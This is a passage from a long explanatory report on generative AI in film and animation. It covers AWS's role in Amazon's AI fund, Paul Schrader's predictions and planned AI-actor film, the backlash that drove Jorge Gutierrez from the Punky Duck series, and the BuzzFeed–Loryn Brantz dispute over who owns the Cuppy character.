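AWS can profit from AI filmmaking even if Prime Video's series fail. It charges customers for computing, and a video model uses computing for every take, including discarded ones. In the fund's announcement, carried by TV Technology, Bakhtiar said that Amazon's business now covered everything "from infrastructure to creative tools to distribution and funding of creative content". A filmmaker could take a grant from Amazon, make the work on its computers and show it on Prime Video.

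Outside the fund, AWS also works with Innovative Dreams, a production company launched in April 2026 that combines Luma's generative tools and AWS's cloud with virtual stages in Manhattan Beach, near Los Angeles. Hoodline (2026) reported that the company wants filmmakers to finish effects shots there instead of sending the work overseas, a goal similar to Cheng's. In September, AWS promoted demonstrations at the IBC trade show in Amsterdam and a breakfast there for broadcasters on the cost and difficulty of changing their technical systems.

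AWS still has plenty of business to win. Its chief executive said in Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* that a "massive amount" of computing still runs on customers' own premises twenty years after AWS began, and that he expected AI to transform many businesses faster than the cloud had. A studio that has always made its effects on its own machines might move to AWS if it needs large AI models for its next series.

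The two Amazon businesses have different interests. Amazon MGM Studios, which does not share Nara with rival studios, benefits most if they cannot make shows as cheaply, while AWS benefits most if every studio adopts AI and rents the computing from Amazon. If AWS succeeds, Prime Video's rivals will also be able to make more shows for the same money, which will shrink Prime Video's cost advantage.

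## Paul Schrader's case for AI scripts and AI actors

Paul Schrader gave the keynote at AI on the Lot on 28 May 2026, the day after Cheng's session, and he expects much more from AI than Amazon does. Cheng says AI will assist human writers and actors, but Schrader thinks it will come up with film ideas, write in a known author's style and replace some performers, including leads. He wrote *Taxi Driver* and *Raging Bull* for the director Martin Scorsese, and directed *American Gigolo* and *First Reformed*. Many of his films follow a lonely man whose guilt or obsession slowly destroys him, so his style is easy to recognise and, it turned out, fairly easy to copy.

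### His views before the keynote

Schrader had praised AI in public for more than a year. According to Fox News, he wrote on Facebook on 16 January 2025 that AI "is smarter than I am" and compared the moment to Garry Kasparov's realisation in 1997 that the computer Deep Blue would beat him at chess. The same day he sent one of his old scripts to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and said its notes were at least as good as any he had received from a film executive. A day later he asked it for a film idea in his own style, then in those of twelve other directors, including Ingmar Bergman, John Ford and David Lynch. He called every idea good and original, and asked why writers should search for months when AI could provide an idea in seconds.

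Kasparov lost under the rules of chess, whereas Schrader was relying on his own taste. Chess is also a poor precedent for replacing performers, because people kept watching human champions long after computers became far stronger.

By October 2025 Schrader had moved on to actors. He told Vanity Fair that he had "a perfect script to do all AI" and that the first AI feature was two years away, according to The A.V. Club's *Paul Schrader claims to have the "perfect script" for an AI-generated feature*. ABC Audio's *Paul Schrader says he has ‘a perfect script’ for an AI-generated film* (2025) quotes him explaining that a novelist describes a character's reaction in words and an actor has another code for it, "but now you're a pixelator", who can create a face and sculpt the emotion on it.

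So part of the appeal is control, since no actor would stand between Schrader and his character. His most famous film, *Taxi Driver*, is a good argument against wanting that control. Schrader wrote only that Travis Bickle talks to himself in the mirror, and Robert De Niro improvised "You talkin' to me?"

His forecast was too cautious. Boykey Sidley (2026) reports in *Crossed Wires* that the Tribeca festival had its first AI-generated feature in June 2026, eight months after the interview.

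### The keynote

When Schrader announced on Facebook that he would speak at the conference, many replies were hostile and some were insulting. "It was as if I shot the family dog," he told the audience, according to *Filmmaker Paul Schrader lets loose in zesty keynote at AI conference*, the fullest account of the speech. Coplan (2026) reported in *Paul Schrader Tried Courting an AI Girlfriend* that he had also just posted about trying to find an AI girlfriend, and that the AI ended the conversation when he persisted. That post probably added to the hostility.

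Schrader spent much of the speech on an experiment with ChatGPT, which he calls "Alex Indigo". He had asked it for a screenplay idea in his own style, and it produced a treatment, or prose outline, titled "The Collection Agency". The story follows a former anti-pornography campaigner who now collects debts and falls apart after becoming obsessed with a younger webcam performer. Schrader also asked for character names and chose Elias Vane for the hero, partly because it sounded biblical, according to Meade County Messenger's *Paul Schrader and the AI Conundrum*.

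Particle.news' *Paul Schrader Says Fully AI Protagonists Could Become Box‑Office Stars* describes this as a live demonstration and gives the title as "The Collection Agent". In the fuller account, Schrader ran the experiment beforehand and read parts of the result aloud. That account seems more reliable because it records the audience's reactions in detail. If it is right, the audience could not see how many attempts he had made or what he had left out.

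He called the treatment "second-rate Schrader", but expected first-rate Schrader "soon enough". He said it was already first-rate *NCIS*, the long-running television crime series. ChatGPT had taken seconds to produce it, while he usually needs four to six months to develop an idea.

Schrader's boldest prediction was that AI characters would become film stars. Hayes, in *Paul Schrader Predicts AI-Generated Protagonists Will Become Box Office Stars*, quoted him as dismissing AI monsters as "jacked-up special effects on steroids". He thought the real money would come from "an AI protagonist, not a hybrid". He expected audiences of "carbon-based fools" to pay to care about "silicon-based creations" and then want the next film. A studio, he said, could invent a new Clint Eastwood who "works for nothing" and "works 24 hours a day".

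People already care about characters who don't exist, such as those in cartoons. But a cartoon character usually has a human voice, and animators work out its gestures. Schrader's "not a hybrid" seems to exclude such help, which makes his prediction much harder to fulfil. By that standard, Amazon's three series are hybrids because they have human voice casts, so even a hit among them would not show that he was right.

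Schrader proposed smaller uses too. After watching *Wicked* on a plane, he wondered why studios pay extras $180 a day "when they look so plastic anyway". At that rate, a crowd of 200 costs $36,000 a day, excluding wardrobe and meals. He also suggested using AI for simple musical scores and for reviving old television properties, according to Particle.news. Old series are well suited to imitation because a model can learn from hundreds of similarly structured episodes. Cheng, by contrast, hopes cheaper production will make studios less dependent on familiar titles.

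Schrader came closest to Amazon's position when he described an AI-assisted project in which he could change a shot or an actor's appearance almost instantly, without calling the actors back or rebuilding the set. In that kind of project, a person has the idea and AI helps produce the pictures. But with "The Collection Agency", the chatbot supplied the story and Schrader picked out what he liked. A studio that got its stories this way would need fewer writers and would have less of the human input that Cheng considers necessary for copyright.

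### What the imitation shows

Schrader believed that ChatGPT had read everything he had ever written "in a matter of a minute". Most of a language model's abilities come from earlier training on an enormous amount of text, though a chatbot can also look things up while it answers. Because Schrader is so famous, the training text would include reviews, interviews and plot summaries, and perhaps some of his scripts. A treatment reads much like a long plot summary, so a model could write a plausible one without having seen any of the scripts.

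The experiment is decent evidence that a chatbot can recognise the elements of a well-documented style and combine them into a new story. It is weaker evidence of quality, because the only judge was Schrader, who knew a chatbot had written the treatment and had chosen it for a speech. A fairer test would give producers ten AI treatments mixed with ten of Schrader's own unused ones, without saying which were which, and ask them to choose the ones they would pay to develop. Repeating the test with an unpublished writer would be a useful comparison, since a model would have little or nothing of that writer's work to copy.

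Singh (2026) reports in *Paul Schrader, the Man Who Wrote Taxi Driver, Asked AI to Write* that Schrader has since gone further. In an interview that The Guardian published on 21 November, he said he had asked an AI for ten ideas for a Paul Schrader film. He thought five were good and three as good as his own. The AI divided one of them into three acts and more than 40 scenes, then wrote the opening, in which moonlight through a gap in the clouds falls on a BMW outside a house. The stage direction was as economical as his own. He said, "I got scared. I walked away from the table."

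This is more impressive than a treatment, because it concerns the writing itself and Schrader knows what a good stage direction has to do. But it is only an opening. In a full script, a scene on page 80 has to make use of what the hero did on page 12, and the film then needs performances, editing and an audience. His figures also don't show steady progress. In January 2025 he called all the ideas good, and in 2026, presumably with a better model, he said only half were good. He may have become harder to impress.

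### The objections and his replies

The most common objection is that ChatGPT can offer a Schrader idea only because Schrader spent fifty years making Schrader films. One of the Facebook users Fox News quoted in 2025 added that new voices would not emerge this way, because AI "won't even know them". In the keynote, Schrader largely accepted the premise. "AI does not create — it combines," he said, though he added that one could say the same of artists. That is a fair answer to people who think a combination can never be original, but it does not help a young writer who is still too little known to be imitated and has to compete with an unlimited supply of second-rate Schrader imitations.

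Other critics object to his idea of what writers do. Schrader asked why writers should search for months for a good idea, and Far Out's *Why are older directors so excited about AI?* answered, "Maybe because that's what being a writer is." Schrader's own account of his method supports this. He spends those four to six months testing an idea, discarding parts of it and finding out whether it gets stronger or collapses. ChatGPT's ten ideas, produced in a few seconds, replace the first afternoon of that work, and somebody still has to find out which of them can sustain a two-hour film.

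Gizmodo's *Paul Schrader Would Rather Use AI Than Just Not Be Racist* was ruder, suggesting that a believable imitation may reveal more about Schrader's creative process at this stage of his career than he would like to admit. The criticism has some merit, since a story about a former anti-pornography campaigner who becomes obsessed with a webcam performer is close to what a film student would write to parody him. But much film and television is at least as formulaic, so this is little reassurance to its writers.

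Far Out also argued that directors of his age can be enthusiastic about AI because they won't have to live with the consequences. Schrader, who turned 80 in July, doesn't dispute it. "I don't have much to fear," he told the conference, and he warned younger filmmakers that they would have to "find another way". His closest suggestion was that a film school should hire "a bunch of techies". Feedbagel's *The Generational Divide in Filmmaking* summarises an article that asked why veterans like him were turning to AI instead of mentoring the next generation.

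Schrader usually replies that resistance is useless. "Those jobs are gone, babe," he said in September, when an interviewer asked about the effect on employment. Even if that forecast is correct, it doesn't settle what filmmakers should do, which is what most of his critics are arguing about.

### *Three Guns at Dawn*

Schrader now plans to make his own AI film, *Three Guns at Dawn*, a crime story about three brothers in South Central Los Angeles who hate one another. One is a corrupt policeman, one deals drugs, and Schrader has described the third both as a serial killer and as a sexual criminal. Schrader wrote the script during the 2023 writers' strike, and its producer, the director Antoine Fuqua, sold it to Netflix, according to World of Reel (2023). Fuqua wanted Schrader to direct. Because the brothers were Black, Schrader feared accusations of cultural appropriation and suggested sharing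 the job with a Black co-director.

Fuqua has since left. At the Venice Film Festival in September 2026, Schrader said he would build the film around "AI-generated human prototypes rather than name actors", according to The A.V. Club's *Paul Schrader says he's ready to make an all-AI-"actor" movie*. He told The Playlist that Black actors had refused to appear in a film with "no good Black people", and that once AI came along he "didn't need Black actors" (*Paul Schrader Says He Turned To AI*, 2026).

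The explanation drew a furious reaction. The director Boots Riley, whose *I Love Boosters* follows three Black women who steal luxury goods, called it a lie, according to Giacomazzo (2026), in *‘Taxi Driver’ Writer Paul Schrader Says AI Means He ‘Didn’t Need Black*. Schrader answered that Riley's "fun-loving shoplifters" were nothing like his three brothers. He then changed his explanation. He said that he could have found Black actors, but not three "bankable" ones, whose names would persuade investors to pay for the film, and that he had the same trouble after rewriting the brothers as white men. He concluded that "AI actors need not be bankable."

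The second explanation is more plausible, but it doesn't explain why he needs AI actors. A film cheap enough to make without bankable stars could also use unknown human actors. The AI version must therefore save a lot on sets, locations and crew, or attract investors who want to back an experiment. Giacomazzo reports that Schrader said he was making the film mainly because the technology fascinated him, which gives some support to the latter.

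Schrader said he also has three films without AI planned, the first due to start shooting in October. Another of his projects, *The Doors of Perception*, is supposed to include 15 minutes of AI-generated drug visions. In November, LiFO's *Ο Πολ Σρέιντερ ετοιμάζει νέα ταινία με AI* (2026) reported that he was still preparing an AI film and felt he was opening "a monster's cage". If he finishes *Three Guns at Dawn*, it will be a much better test of his prediction about AI stars than anything in the keynote, because its leads will have neither famous faces nor fans.

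### Other established directors

Most of the established directors who have taken up AI want less from it than Schrader does. Martin Scorsese became an adviser to Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, in June 2026, but his interest is in storyboards, according to *Boots Riley on Martin Scorsese's AI Embrace* (Ruimy, 2026). Riley still attacked him within a day. According to *Filmmakers tout AI's use in Hollywood at the other film festival* (Angelo, 2026), Steven Soderbergh said he would use "a lot of AI" in a film he hopes to make about the Spanish-American War, and Darren Aronofsky has started an AI studio, Primordial Soup. James Cameron wants to learn the tools but insists that AI must never replace actors. Guillermo del Toro said he would "rather die" than use generative AI, according to Michigan Public's *Filmmaker Guillermo del Toro says 'I'd rather die' than use generative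 AI* (2025). Age therefore explains only part of the division, although Kane Parsons, the 20-year-old director of the horror hit *Backrooms*, fits Far Out's theory. He told an interviewer that he would probably make generative AI "disappear forever" if he could, according to The Bulwark's *The Thoughtlessness of AI Filmmaking*.

The Romanian director Radu Jude has already finished *Dracula*, a film with AI images. In Film Comment's *Vulgar Spirits*, he said he had come to find "a trashy digital poetry" in such images, and that almost-right pictures suited a vampire, who only imitates the living. Jude could use the images' faults, but Schrader needs his three brothers to pass for people.

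## The artists' case against the series, and why Punky Duck's creator withdrew

Schrader's enthusiasm for AI probably surprised few people, but Gutierrez's appearance at the same conference did surprise people, because he had mocked the technology online in each of the previous three years. Artists who liked him for that now saw him presenting an AI series for Amazon. He received most of the criticism, although nearly all of the complaints applied equally to the other two shows.

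### Training on other people's work

Billy West, the voice of Fry in *Futurama*, wrote that AI throws the works of "millions of artists and wordsmiths" into a blender and pours out whatever the user orders. He called Gutierrez "a soul stealer, a grave robber of sorts" for using it, according to Tangermann in *Amazon’s AI-Generated Animated Series Canceled After Relentless Derision*.

A model can draw a punk duck because it learned from drawings that people made, often for a living. Developers usually did not ask or pay those people, and the model now competes with them for work. It can take commissions from thousands of illustrators at once, unlike a student who learns by copying the masters, to whom defenders of AI often compare it. Grupo de Diarios América's *La IA vuelve a generar debate, ahora en la animación* (2026) reports that Bito Riveros, founder of the Chilean studio Digital Genki,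 said AI relies on styles other people created and that this is close to plagiarism. He wants governments to regulate AI because he thinks nobody can escape it.

Amazon's answer is that it has the rights to the material it trained its own models on, but Nara also uses other companies' models.

Some artists object even to a studio training AI on its own library. Sam Tung is a storyboard artist who sits on the AI task force of the Animation Guild, the union for Hollywood animation workers. In VIP+'s *Why Studios Training AI on Artist Work Has Risks*, he said a studio can do what it likes with drawings it hired someone to make. But he said that making designs that go into the studio's training data is "effectively digging your own grave", because they make the system better at the artist's job.

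The disagreement is partly about whether the legal owner's permission is enough or the person who made the drawings must also agree. If the owner's permission is enough, Amazon could meet the objection by training a model from scratch on its own catalogue. Otherwise it would also need to ask its artists, and it does not appear to have said that it did. Loryn Brantz's dispute with BuzzFeed over the cupcake is about the same question.

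### Jobs and how people learn them

Many of the posts attacking the fund predicted that AI would replace artists. Gutierrez himself had made a more specific argument in 2024, warning that if AI kept apprentices from becoming veterans, a generation of creators "will not be able to make hit movies and series", according to Clownfish TV's *Animator Jorge Gutierrez got death threats over AI. Then he quit* (2026).

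Beginners in animation often clean up other people's drawings, design minor props or make small corrections to storyboards. The work is dull, but they learn from it, and some of them later direct. If a studio uses software for this work instead, it saves money now, but the industry has fewer experienced directors in fifteen years. No single studio has much reason to prevent this, since the beginners it trains may leave for a rival.

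Even if Cheng is right that AI will create more jobs overall, that doesn't refute this argument. He also says that experienced people who learn the tools become more valuable, which if anything supports it, because a veteran with good software may no longer need three juniors.

Supporters of AI have a better reply, summarised by Gizmodo (2026), that the tools could let in aspiring animators who cannot get professional equipment or training. A 22-year-old might direct a short instead of tidying up someone else's. She would learn a lot, though probably less about drawing. She would not earn a wage while learning, but a grant from the fund could help.

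Some artists also told VIP+ they worried that studios would cut their teams or limit artists to cleaning up what AI produced. The hand corrections on *Flicker* give them some reason to worry.

### Poor pictures and electricity

Whoever vandalised Gutierrez's Wikipedia page wrote that he had partnered with Amazon to make "AI slop", a common insult for careless AI material produced in bulk. Critics had little to base this on without the pilot, and nobody appears to have published a detailed criticism of the images released. Most people were therefore guessing from other AI video they had seen, which was reasonable given that Amazon itself complains of drifting characters and choppy motion in ordinary generators.

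West told Gutierrez, "We need your true self!", an objection that would apply even if the animation had no visible faults. Gutierrez could reply that he designed the characters himself. But an animator also expresses a character through movement, such as the way it hesitates or falls over, and a model would have supplied at least some of that movement.

Opponents of generative AI also often object to its electricity use. The argument is stronger for video than for text, because each second contains many frames and a team may discard dozens of takes. But none of the best-known critics of the three series seems to have said much about it, and Amazon does not appear to have published energy figures for Nara. Conventional 3D animation also runs many computers for long periods. A fair comparison would set the electricity used per finished minute of AI animation, including training and rejected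 takes, against that used by the computers and offices of a larger crew working for longer. Without those figures, nobody can say which method uses more.

### Whether a respected artist should take part

Lang wrote that many critics saw Gutierrez's partnership with Amazon as an endorsement of tools that threaten jobs and exploit artists' protected work. The A.V. Club's *Director Jorge Gutiérrez becomes inaugural dropout from Amazon's inaugural AI series* called him "perhaps the only creator of note" in the fund.

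Gutierrez's reputation made him useful to Amazon in a way that BuzzFeed was not. A producer could tell a crew reluctant to use AI that the creator of *El Tigre* was already using it, and the next director to receive an offer would find it easier to accept. Gutierrez owed part of that reputation to the artists who had drawn his films and defended his work, which helps explain why some of them called his decision a betrayal.

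He defended himself in an update to Cartoon Brew: "Artists driving tech, and not the other way around, is my goal." The argument is that if artists refuse to take part, engineers and executives will design the tools without them. *Flicker* is some evidence for this, since its animators got better control over poses by working with a scientist.

But someone can influence how a tool works without having a say in how many people a studio employs or whose drawings are used for training. Amazon has not disclosed Gutierrez's terms, and there is no sign that he had a say in either. In *Threats Silenced Punky Duck*, markspierce strongly defended him but thought critics could fairly have asked who owned the designs, how many artists the project employed and whether his name was "being used to humanize a machine pipeline". Without those answers, outsiders can't tell whether he was in control.

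Patricio Escala, one of the creators of the Chilean short *Historia de un Oso*, stands between the two sides. He considers AI inevitable and blames the lack of rules for polarising the debate. He wants agreements inspired by Danish copyright law that would protect artists' work and each person's right to their own identity. Good rules would make the decision easier for someone like Gutierrez, who could use a tool without having to vouch for how its developer had trained it.

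### The Animation Guild

The Animation Guild does not appear to have issued a statement on Amazon's fund, but it has commented publicly on a similar deal. When Disney agreed to license its characters to OpenAI for the video generator Sora, the guild published an open letter, which Cartoon Brew transcribed. The guild complained that its members had created many of those characters but "never received compensation" when Disney licensed them, and would get nothing from AI videos either. It asked both companies how they would use animators' work, and whether Disney would pay the artists, writers and technicians behind popular characters.

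Cartoon Brew pointed out that the deal excluded performers' faces and voices but gave animators no such protection. Cheng also did not name animators among the people Amazon promises its studio will always use.

Clownfish TV, which compiles other outlets' reporting, cites a 2024 guild report in which 67% of members opposed the use of AI at work and 61% were extremely concerned about their job prospects. If those figures are right, the guild was unlikely to welcome the fund.

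### Gutierrez before the announcement

Gutierrez needed more than a decade to get *The Book of Life* approved. Several large animation studios rejected it before Guillermo del Toro produced it, and it came out in 2014. Netflix later shelved another of his films, *I, Chihuahua*.

Gutierrez shared memes against AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and in 2025 called it a "mutant AI cockroach", according to *Jorge Gutierrez faces backlash over use of AI in 'Punky Duck'* (2026). Clownfish TV, a weaker source for his exact views, adds that he reportedly described the training data as essentially stolen and compared generative AI to a machine gun.

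Then Amazon greenlit *Punky Duck* two months after his first pitch. Clownfish TV reports that production took up about five weeks of that time, which would explain the conflicting figures for the pilot. The greenlight came "to my complete surprise", he told Cartoon Brew, adding, "Taking a chance on an original feels like a miracle these days!" He had spent many years waiting for studios, so he had an obvious reason to accept the offer.

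That does not explain why his old objections no longer applied. According to Clownfish TV, one fan politely asked him what had changed his mind about "the theft and the damage to artists". Gutierrez said what he hoped to achieve with AI, but he does not appear to have answered the question.

### 27 to 29 May

On Wednesday 27 May, Gutierrez told the conference audience that using the tools was like "having sex and then they hand you the baby", meaning that the result came absurdly fast. Clownfish TV reported that many people took the remark as dismissive of the work that goes into animation. He also called making something so quickly "the most rebellious, punk rock thing you can do right now", although he was working for Amazon.

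He was more careful in writing. He told the Los Angeles Times that it was "a big experiment" that might not work, and that he would be "as cautious and ethical as possible". As angry replies arrived, he posted that he would leave the comments open so that people could "get it all out", but would report any death threats, and he asked people to leave his family alone. Bleeding Cool's *Jorge R. Gutierrez Cutting Ties with Amazon/AI Animation Program* dates the X version of the post to 28 May. When somebody edited his Wikipedia page to call him a "sellout", he shared a screenshot and said he found it funny.

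Del Toro also posted several times on 28 May while promoting *I Am Frankelda*, the first Mexican stop-motion feature, which he had helped to make. He described it and other animated films as "made by humans for humans". He used the phrase again about his own next film and said that whoever joined such an adventure was "doing the animation Gods' work".

Del Toro did not mention Gutierrez. Kotaku (2026) connected the two, noting that del Toro had produced *The Book of Life* and posted soon after the *Punky Duck* announcement. The timing suggests a link, but he could easily have written the same posts without the announcement, since he had films to promote and had attacked AI for years. In 2022 he endorsed the Japanese director Hayao Miyazaki's description of it as "an insult to life itself", according to Clownfish TV. It is not known whether Gutierrez took the posts personally.

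Gutierrez wrote that he was "learning a lot" from his critics and was "absolutely understanding the concern of using AI to assist an animation pipeline", but it is unclear when. 80 Level's *Jorge R. Gutierrez Drops Out of Amazon's GenAI Creators' Fund Program* mentions a post about the feedback from the day before he quit, while markspierce, relying on IndieWire, places the conciliatory post about an hour before he quit. These may be two different posts.

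On Friday 29 May he announced that he was leaving, writing, "Actions speak louder than words." He said he had wanted to show new and experienced artists "driving this new tech", and he promised to "try harder".

### How large the reaction was

The best-known analysis of the backlash is *Reactionary Fandoms Post Outrage at Amazon MGM Studios’ AI-Assisted Animation Program* (2026), published on 2 June by Graphika, a company that maps online communities by how their members interact. Graphika labelled it "Brand Protection", which indicates that it was meant for companies concerned about their brands.

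Graphika found criticism on X, Facebook, Threads, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit. It attributed the backlash to animation-focused communities and to "reactionary fandoms", a term it does not define. Critics called the fund a threat to human animators, attacked the shows and their makers, and accused Gutierrez of betraying artists. Graphika, which often investigates coordinated campaigns, did not report one here.

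Graphika gives only two figures, both for single posts. Gutierrez's withdrawal post had 4.1 million views on X, and Brantz's post attacking BuzzFeed had 52,400 on Instagram. It does not say how many posts or accounts it examined, or what share of them were hostile.

Even with those numbers, the analysis could not measure general opinion. People who post about an animation fund care about it far more than most viewers do, and platforms tend to spread posts that provoke a response. The 4.1 million views don't show what viewers thought either, because they include views from people who were delighted that Gutierrez had quit, people who were sorry and people who had never heard of him, and one person can account for several views. To find out what the public thought, a researcher would have to survey a random sample, including people with no prior opinion.

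Graphika's timeline also shows that activity peaked on 29 May, the day Gutierrez left. Some of that activity was presumably a reaction to his departure, so not all of it could have pressured him to leave.

### Why he left

Gutierrez gave no specific reason for withdrawing in his statement. He came closest in a separate post, reported by Tangermann, where he wrote that "the racist stuff and the attack on my kid were too much". Some users accused him of inventing this to deflect criticism. The press reports do not reproduce the threats, so the public knows about them mainly from him, but nobody has produced evidence that he made them up.

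Others were more certain about his motives. Tangermann attributed the withdrawal to the extent of the backlash. Clownfish TV judged that staying was doing him more harm than the experiment was worth, especially as he had other work. According to markspierce, he was coerced, and his apology resembled a confession at a show trial.

Gutierrez may also have changed his mind. He had believed most of the objections a year earlier, and he said he understood them before or around the time he quit. Someone who only wanted the abuse to stop could have left without promising to do better, though a frightened person might write such an apology to make it stop. Fear for his family and sympathy with his critics could both have influenced his decision.

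Many of those critics rejected the threats. One Reddit user quoted by Tangermann was glad that Gutierrez had dropped out but hated that people had threatened him. Still, Gutierrez faced the criticism and the threats together, so it is hard to credit his withdrawal to the critics' arguments alone.

The writer markspierce predicts that artists will keep using AI but hide it until their work is finished. This is plausible, and the hidden use would be hard to detect. It would be bad for the critics too, since they can't question the terms of a project they don't know about.

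Amazon did not immediately respond to TheWrap's request for comment for *Jorge Gutierrez Drops Out of Amazon’s GenAI Series After Backlash*, and Graphika wrote on 2 June that the company had still not publicly responded to the backlash. Amazon does not appear to have explained since what the withdrawal meant for the fund.

Gutierrez was also developing a Speedy Gonzales film with Warner Bros. and two adult animations about Mexican wrestling, and he had revived *I, Chihuahua* with the British company Snafu Pictures, according to Cartoon Brew's *‘I, Chihuahua’ Kicks Out At Two*. These projects all need animators willing to work with him, which may have been another reason to leave Amazon quickly, though he has not said so.

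## Who owns a character and who owns what AI makes from it

Loryn Brantz invented the cupcake in *Cupcake & Friends*, but BuzzFeed says it owns the character. BuzzFeed is probably right, in which case Brantz could not use copyright to stop the series. It is less certain how much of the AI-made footage anyone can own, and whether AI developers had the right to train their models on other people's work.

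### How Cuppy became famous

Brantz joined BuzzFeed in 2014 and rose to creative director, according to BuzzFeed Animation Lab's *Animation Creative Director for The Good Advice Cupcake*. Her cupcake character, Cuppy, swears a lot and gives encouraging advice. A comic about Cuppy went viral in 2017, and in early 2018 Brantz and her colleague Zee Myers decided to build a brand around the character. By October 2019, Cuppy had 2.5 million Instagram followers, merchandise at Hot Topic and a book, according to *Meet the Three SVA Alumni Behind BuzzFeed's 'Good Advice Cupcake'* (Ferguson, 2019). BuzzFeed also made an eight-episode web series that year. Brantz once predicted "a hit TV show on a streaming platform" for the Cuppy team.

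Reports differ on when she left BuzzFeed. IBTimes UK's *'An Assault on Artists'* gives 2023. Clownfish TV's *Good Advice Cupcake creator slams BuzzFeed’s Amazon MGM AI animation deal* says BuzzFeed laid off her and much of the animation team in January 2024 and cancelled her show. BuzzFeed Animation Lab's *About us* page, whose statistics are dated 14 December 2023, credits her as Cuppy's creator but doesn't list her among current staff. That fits a 2023 departure, unless BuzzFeed edited the list later.

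### What Brantz and BuzzFeed say

Brantz says somebody told her early on that BuzzFeed was in talks about Cuppy. According to Synnistry's *Why BuzzFeed Can Legally Turn Cuppy Into an AI Series*, writers had also approached her about scripts for the character. She pleaded with Jonah Peretti, then BuzzFeed's chief executive, not to go ahead. She says he tried to persuade her to sign a non-disclosure agreement and that she refused.

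She made this public on Instagram on 27 May, the day Amazon announced the series. She wrote that BuzzFeed had "repeatedly assured me in good faith" that it would do nothing with Cuppy without her input, but had offered her "no legal options". She called the new version "a soulless AI puppet" and asked people to boycott BuzzFeed and "any AI-produced or adjacent animation".

In a statement to Cartoon Brew (*‘Good Advice Cupcake’ Creator Loryn Brantz Condemns BuzzFeed’s AI Animation Plans*), BuzzFeed replied that it "would have loved" Brantz to take part and had explained to her that people would develop the writing, storytelling and animation, using AI as a tool. BuzzFeed said that she opposed AI in every form and that it respected her decision to stay out, but that her opposition "cannot determine how BuzzFeed develops IP that it owns" or stop other creators from doing their work.

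That is a reasonable position for a company that spent years paying people to make Cuppy popular. The Webby Awards' *BuzzFeed's "The Good Advice Cupcake Show"* credits Brantz as creator, but also other writers, a director, animators and voice actors. Studios often revive old characters without the people who invented them.

BuzzFeed had called Brantz Cuppy's creator on its website, but in its statement it described her only as one of the full-time employees who had "worked to bring Cuppy to life". This wording plays down her part in inventing Cuppy and stresses her employment, on which the company's claim to the character depends.

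The two accounts of the approach to Brantz can both be true. Companies routinely ask for a non-disclosure agreement before they discuss an unannounced deal, so Peretti may have been trying to involve her. Brantz could still reasonably have feared that signing would stop her from objecting in public. The conflict over the earlier assurances is harder to resolve. BuzzFeed did not mention them in its reply, and neither side appears to have published her employment contract, the proposed agreement or any message containing a promise. The public therefore doesn't know who made the assurances, when, or whether "input" meant a veto.

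BuzzFeed also compared its use of AI to Walt Disney's adoption of Xerox machines to make "inbetweening" easier. Brantz replied in C21Media's *Cuppy creator slams BuzzFeed Studios over Amazon AI animation based on character* that the machines only transferred the animators' lines so that nobody had to draw everything twice. She is right about the technique. From around 1960, Disney used the machines to copy pencil drawings onto the transparent sheets that went under the camera, which replaced tracing by hand. In-betweeners, who draw the poses between an animator's main poses, were still needed. The comparison is stronger for the effect on jobs, because many of the people who traced the drawings lost their work.

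Brantz said she was considering legal action but was "not feeling as optimistic as usual", according to IBTimes UK. No lawsuit or settlement appears to have become public since.

### Work made for hire

Under US copyright law, a work that an employee creates within the scope of the job is a work made for hire. The employer is automatically its legal author and owns the copyright unless both sides sign a document that gives ownership to someone else.

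An employee can create things outside the job, so Brantz's employment alone doesn't settle who owns the character, though Synnistry and Clownfish TV both treat it as if it does. Courts generally ask whether the work was the kind the employer hired the employee to do, whether she did it mostly during working hours and at the workplace, and whether she meant at least partly to serve the employer. For example, a BuzzFeed accountant who drew a cupcake at home on a Sunday would probably own the drawing.

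In Her Campus' *How She Got There*, Brantz said she spent her days at BuzzFeed drawing or writing comics, the kind of work that produced Cuppy. Ferguson describes the cupcake as a cartoon that Brantz made for another project while she was a BuzzFeed employee.

Brantz's best argument would be that she first drew Cuppy for a private book proposal, before BuzzFeed made its versions. If so, she might own those drawings, and BuzzFeed's versions would be based on them. IBTimes UK traces Cuppy to a rejected idea for a children's book, and Synnistry reports that a Disney publishing imprint turned it down. Brantz already wrote children's books for Disney outside her BuzzFeed job. The date of the first sketch, and what she was working on when she made it, could matter more than anything in the public argument so far.

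Even then, her employment contract might have transferred the drawings to BuzzFeed. Such contracts can cover more than ordinary office work, depending on their wording. In the dispute over Bratz dolls, the toy company Mattel claimed designs by an employee, Carter Bryant, because he had signed over anything he created "at any time" during his employment. An appeals court decided in 2010 that the phrase could be read to include or exclude nights and weekends, and sent the case back for a new trial.

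Bookshare lists Brantz as a copyright holder of the 2019 Cuppy book, *Grab Life by the Balls*. This helps her only slightly, since an author can own a book's text while a company owns the character in it. She may also be too late to sue. Someone who claims to own a US copyright generally has three years to sue after another party openly and clearly rejects that claim, and BuzzFeed has treated Cuppy as its own for much longer. Brantz has publicly called Cuppy "my character" but based her complaint on broken assurances, which suggests she may not expect to win on ownership.

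If Cuppy is a work made for hire, BuzzFeed's copyright in the comics published in 2017 lasts until the end of 2112. An author who signs away a copyright can usually reclaim the US rights after about 35 years, but the maker of a work made for hire has no such right.

The rule is different for freelancers, whose contributions to a film or series can be works made for hire only if they and the company agree to it in a signed document. Gutierrez's position on *Punky Duck* therefore probably depends on his unpublished contract.

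### Moral rights

Many countries also let artists keep moral rights in a work after someone else owns it. These usually include a right to be credited and a right to object to harmful changes. Brantz's complaint that BuzzFeed turned a character based on her personality into a puppet resembles a moral rights complaint.

US law gives her almost no protection here. The Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990 covers paintings, drawings, prints, sculptures and some photographs, but only as single originals or in signed and numbered editions of 200 or fewer. It excludes films, books, electronic publications and merchandise, which is nearly everything Cuppy has appeared in. It also excludes works made for hire.

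Brantz might have a stronger case abroad. In 1991 France's highest civil court sided with the heirs of the American director John Huston, who objected to the broadcast of a colourised version of his black-and-white film *The Asphalt Jungle*. The film's US owner could legally colourise it in the United States, but the court applied French moral rights to the broadcast in France. Brantz could try a similar argument if Prime Video releases the series in France. She would have to show that French law treats her as Cuppy's author and that the series distorts her work, and a victory might affect only France.

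### What a contract could have secured

Since the law gave Brantz so little, she would have needed a written agreement, and the best time to ask for one was probably early 2018, when BuzzFeed wanted her help to turn a popular cartoon into a business. It could have included:

- Approval: BuzzFeed would need her consent for a new series, or at least for the use of generative AI.
- Reversion: the rights would return to her if BuzzFeed stopped making Cuppy material for, say, three years.
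- First refusal: she could match an outside company's offer before BuzzFeed accepted it.
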